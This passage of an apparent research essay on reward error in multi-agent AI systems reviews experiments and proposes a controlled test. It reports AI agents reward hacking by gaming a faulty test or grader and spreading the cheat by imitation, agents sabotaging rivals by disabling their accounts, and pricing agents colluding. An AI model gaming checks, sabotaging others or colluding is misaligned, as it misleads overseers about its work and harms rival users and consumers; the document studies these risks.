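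If agents train against each other, they don't need this knowledge. Each agent can subtract its own penalty from its own rewards and respond to what the others do. The assumption matters when firms prepare their agents separately. Suppose two firms have perfectly accurate estimates for the cooperation game, but firm 1's data consist mostly of mutual cooperation and firm 2's mostly of mutual defection. With the same error allowances as before, agent 1 cooperates whatever agent 2 does. If agent 2 knows this, it cooperates too, and both get 1. But if firm 2 assumes that firm 1 has data like its own, agent 2 may expect agent 1 to defect, and therefore defect itself. Agent 1 then gets 0.01 and agent 2 gets 0.99.

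Private uncertainty sets can also restart the chain of doubt from the investment game. Suppose both agents know that their reward models assign joint investment a payoff of 0.6 each, but each agent knows only its own error allowance w. If the firms' data are similar, each agent's allowance is a rough guide to the other's. An agent with a w above 0.6 never invests, so an agent with a slightly smaller w has to worry that the other won't invest, and so on. If the allowances can vary widely, this reasoning rules out investing for every w above 0.1. With allowances of 0.15, neither agent invests, although both investing would be an equilibrium if they knew each other's allowances.

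## What experiments with interacting AI agents show

Most of the results so far concern agents that respond to payoffs. Language-model agents also copy one another, overlook messages and react to the wording of their instructions, so a group of them can do badly for reasons unrelated to reward error. To show that a reward error caused a bad outcome, an experiment has to change only the error.

### A faulty test, alone and in a team

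Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written to fit particular test inputs and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent could still pass by cheating, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for that test's input.

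Some agents worked alone, while others could open a record of their teammates' code. In most conditions, the record also showed whether an automatic check had accepted each submission. The check accepted any code that passed the visible tests. The table gives the main results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used in most of the 17 experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
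|---|---|
| No record (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected all but 1 of 172 | 34% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |
| Network of 256 agents, no neighbour cheating | 2% |

In the networks, each agent saw six neighbours' latest code, without labels, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Having many agents was not enough to cause cheating, since only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 with an empty record.

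The rate of cheating also varied by model. After seeing one accepted cheat, 86% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%, and 58% of gpt-5.6-terra agents did, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Why the same flaw did more harm in a group

The reward signal had the same large flaw whether agents worked alone or together. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the check gave correct code 0 instead of 1 and a cheat 1 instead of 0. The reward error ε was therefore 1, and the single-agent bound of 2ε ruled out no outcome. Agents working alone did well only because they rarely exploited the flaw, but cheating became common once agents saw a teammate do it. Shang and colleagues found the same kind of protection in training, where reward errors do little harm if they fall on responses that the policy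 rarely gives.

This can happen without a change of equilibrium. Each of Vaid's agents faced a single-agent problem, because its score depended only on its own code. A teammate's cheating did not alter what an agent could gain by cheating, but the information the agent had about its problem did change. In the cooperation game, by contrast, each agent's payoff depends mostly on what the other does.

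One of two explanations Vaid considers is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Among agents that had seen no cheating but had read a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 did. The sentence also explains why 33% of agents in one team experiment cheated in the first round, before there was any cheating to copy.

The other explanation is that the record shows agents how to cheat. This would explain why agents often copied rejected cheats, which showed them a method but gave them no permission to use it. Yet when single agents saw a working cheat as an anonymous piece of code, the number that cheated rose only from 4 to 12 out of 60. Attributing the code to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference in that experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the permission explanation. Agents were also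 much more likely to copy cheats written by other agents than by the experimenters (48 versus 11 out of 84), so factors other than permission and method may be involved.

The effect lasted within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A change in incentives would still affect the new agent, but the effect could disappear if the first agent had been imitating something in the conversation.

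Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, and 82% copied one labelled as accepted. Vaid recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, which would correct the reward error before agents could spread its effects by copying one another.

Competition, as well as imitation, may spread cheating among agents. Import AI's *DeepMind’s cheating math agents; populist AI policies; and Forethought theorizes a nightwatchman* (2026), a newsletter issue, quotes a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on 71 open problems. The agents had correctly solved 37 of them when one agent discovered a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and 27 minutes later the group had "solved" the other 34. According to DeepMind,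 some agents were reluctant at first and adopted the exploit because of competitive pressure. If agents fall behind when others cheat, cheating by some changes the incentives of the rest. But this was one simulation, and it cannot separate the effect of competitive pressure from that of copying.

### Shared tasks and conflicting goals

Groups can also fail when the agents want the same thing and nothing is wrong with the scoring. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only individual agents knew showed that the other was better. A single agent with the same goal and all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other models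 only 17% to 36%.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistake at once. When agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time. Like a shared reward error in the effort model, such mistakes don't average out as the group grows.

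Working together can help when the parts of a task are separate. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked independently. But the agents sharing a forum used about four times as much text and searched more of the code. In the code that both sets of agents searched, they found flaws at about the same rate per unit of text.

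Anthropic also gave agents incompatible goals. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the others. Every model tested sabotaged its rivals, for example by disabling their accounts or running scripts that repeatedly stopped their programs. Each model went through 120 episodes. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unresolved.

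No outcome could satisfy all three instructions, so better reward models for each one would not have removed this conflict. Anthropic compared how different AI models handled the same conflict, so the experiment measures how well each model handles conflicting goals and does not measure how much harm a reward error does.

### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied users whose requests competed for something they shared. In some runs a single agent served everyone, and in others each user had a separate agent. The researchers tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four environments. The table compares the single agent with teams of agents that could message one another.

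| | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, with patients' information spread over several calls: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

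In the fourth environment, assistants arranged group meals and trips. The single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

Paliskara and colleagues scored both arrangements by the same rules, so an error in those rules cannot explain the gap. But a team has more agents, and each starts with its own user's goal and only part of the information. The comparison does not separate the effects of these three differences.

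The agents' action records mainly suggest weak coordination. In the budget environment, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not be the only reason. Adding an agent to direct the others raised the score at every team size. In the meals and trips environment, the agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in at least 94% of completed orders and bookings. But it often placed the order before the message appeared in its working text, so it could see the request only 47% to 67% of the time.

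Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes with a rule that blocked orders until the agent had read its messages. The agent honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 45% of reruns without the rule. The rule did not change the users' goals or the scoring, so this is good evidence that missed messages caused many of the failures.

Agent teams can do worse when they communicate more. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without direct messages and 70% with them, although both kinds of team could read shared patient notes. Better instructions raised the messaging teams' success rate to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. These instructions told agents to act on information from other callers and not to offer urgent patients alternatives to a same-day visit. The second instruction also changed what the agents were trying to achieve, so the improvement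 did not come only from better coordination.

Teams working on one shared task often do no better than a single agent either. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using the same tools and scoring. At most one system did better, and the other five trailed by 2.6 to 11.3 percentage points. All used GPT-4.1, an older model, so newer agents may coordinate better. The experiment varied how the work was organised, but not the reward error.

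### Pricing agents and small changes of wording

The outcome of a repeated game can change greatly without any reward error, because the same rewards can support several equilibria. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms and told each to maximise its firm's long-run profit. Each agent could see both firms' prices and its own sales for the previous 100 periods, but could communicate with its rival only through prices.

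Prices rose above the one-shot Nash equilibrium under two versions of the instructions, neither of which mentioned collusion. One version repeated the emphasis on long-run profit, and the other pointed out that a lower price could increase sales. The first led to higher prices than the second and to near-monopoly profits. Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in a later check with GPT-5.2.

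Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, gives the demand formula, which shows how the same payoffs can support such different prices. With costs of 1, the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. Each firm earns about 22.3 per period if both charge the Nash price and 33.7 if both charge the monopoly price. If one firm undercuts the monopoly price as profitably as it can, it earns 41.2 for one period. By the trigger-strategy condition, the firms can sustain the monopoly price if

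γ ≥ (41.2 − 33.7)/(41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 0.4.

For firms at least this patient, always charging the Nash price is also an equilibrium. A change in wording could therefore move the agents from one equilibrium to another even if their rewards stayed the same.

Fish and colleagues found evidence that fear of retaliation helped keep prices high. When they rewound a simulation and replaced an agent's notes with notes about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. In ordinary runs, agents also responded to a rival's low price by setting low prices for several periods, which is consistent with gradual punishment.

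Anthropic's pricing experiment varied whether agents could communicate privately. Three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

Garra used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat the experiment by Fish and colleagues, running each version of the instructions 21 times for 300 periods. The average price exceeded the Nash price in 76% of runs with the version that emphasized long-run profit and in 29% of runs with the other version. Prices were further from the monopoly level than in the original experiment, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

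Garra then tried three ways to lower prices. A written warning reduced overpricing but did not end it. Deducting expected legal damages from profits brought prices close to the Nash level and removed the statistically significant difference between the two versions. Adding a third firm that set prices at random pushed prices below the Nash benchmark for that market.

The deducted damages changed the agents' payoffs, which is the closest these pricing experiments come to a reward error. But Garra designed the deductions to discourage high prices. They were not small accidental errors, and the agents did not train on them. The result shows that changing rewards can work better than a warning, but it does not show how accurate a reward model needs to be.

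### A controlled test of reward error

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact, and that errors acceptable in a single system could compound in networks of agents. Vaid's results support the concern about testing. A developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna agents alone would have seen 7% cheat and missed that 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat.

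Neither Vaid's experiments nor those of Anthropic, Paliskara or Fish and their colleagues varied the size of a reward error, so they don't show whether small errors compound. Zhang and colleagues came closer by training agents on rewards learned from preference data. But they varied which behaviour the data contained, which can change the size, location and direction of the errors at once.

An experimenter could control the errors directly by training agents in the cooperation game, where cooperating raises an agent's own payoff by t = 0.01. As before, the reward model would score defecting on a cooperator 0.02 too high and cooperating with a defector 0.02 too low. The table shows what should happen if agents learn to choose the action with the higher reward.

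| Training condition | Reward error | Predicted behaviour | True payoff to each learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents learn | 0 | both cooperate | 1 |
| One agent learns while the other always cooperates | 0.02 | the learner defects | 0.99 |
| Both agents learn | 0.02 | both defect | 0 |
| Both agents learn from the sum of their learned payoffs | 0.02 | both cooperate | 1 |
| Both agents learn and see a record of others defecting | 0 | both cooperate | 1 |

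With a reward error of 0.02, a learner loses 0.01 when its partner's behaviour is fixed and 1 when its partner also learns from the flawed rewards. There are always two agents, so the difference comes from their interaction, not from group size.

The remaining conditions test other explanations. If agents fail to cooperate even without reward errors, the cause is learning or coordination. If they cooperate under accurate rewards but defect after seeing the record, they are imitating. Training both agents on the sum of their rewards gives them the same goal. Cooperation then adds 1 to the learned total, far more than the errors can cancel, so the errors would not explain a collapse in cooperation in this condition either.

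The experimenter should also vary t and the size of the error. With this pattern of errors, cooperation should collapse when the error exceeds t, so raising t from 0.01 to 0.03 should triple the error needed to cause a collapse. Imitation alone gives no reason to expect this relationship.

Details of the training could hide the effect. Language models may associate the word "cooperate" with being helpful, so the actions should have neutral names. A strong penalty for departing from the starting policy would also hide small differences in reward, as entropy regularization did. A weaker penalty, or a larger t with proportionally larger errors, would make the result easier to see. Each condition would need many separate training runs, because each pair of agents that learn together provides only one independent result.

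The cooperation game cannot show whether errors affect which equilibrium agents reach, because it has only one under the true rewards. The aisle game could show this. Its two equilibria in which one robot goes and the other waits remain equilibria under any error below 0.2, but such errors might still change how often agents reach each one. Agents can reach either one even with perfect rewards, so the experimenter would have to compare the frequencies over many runs with and without the error.
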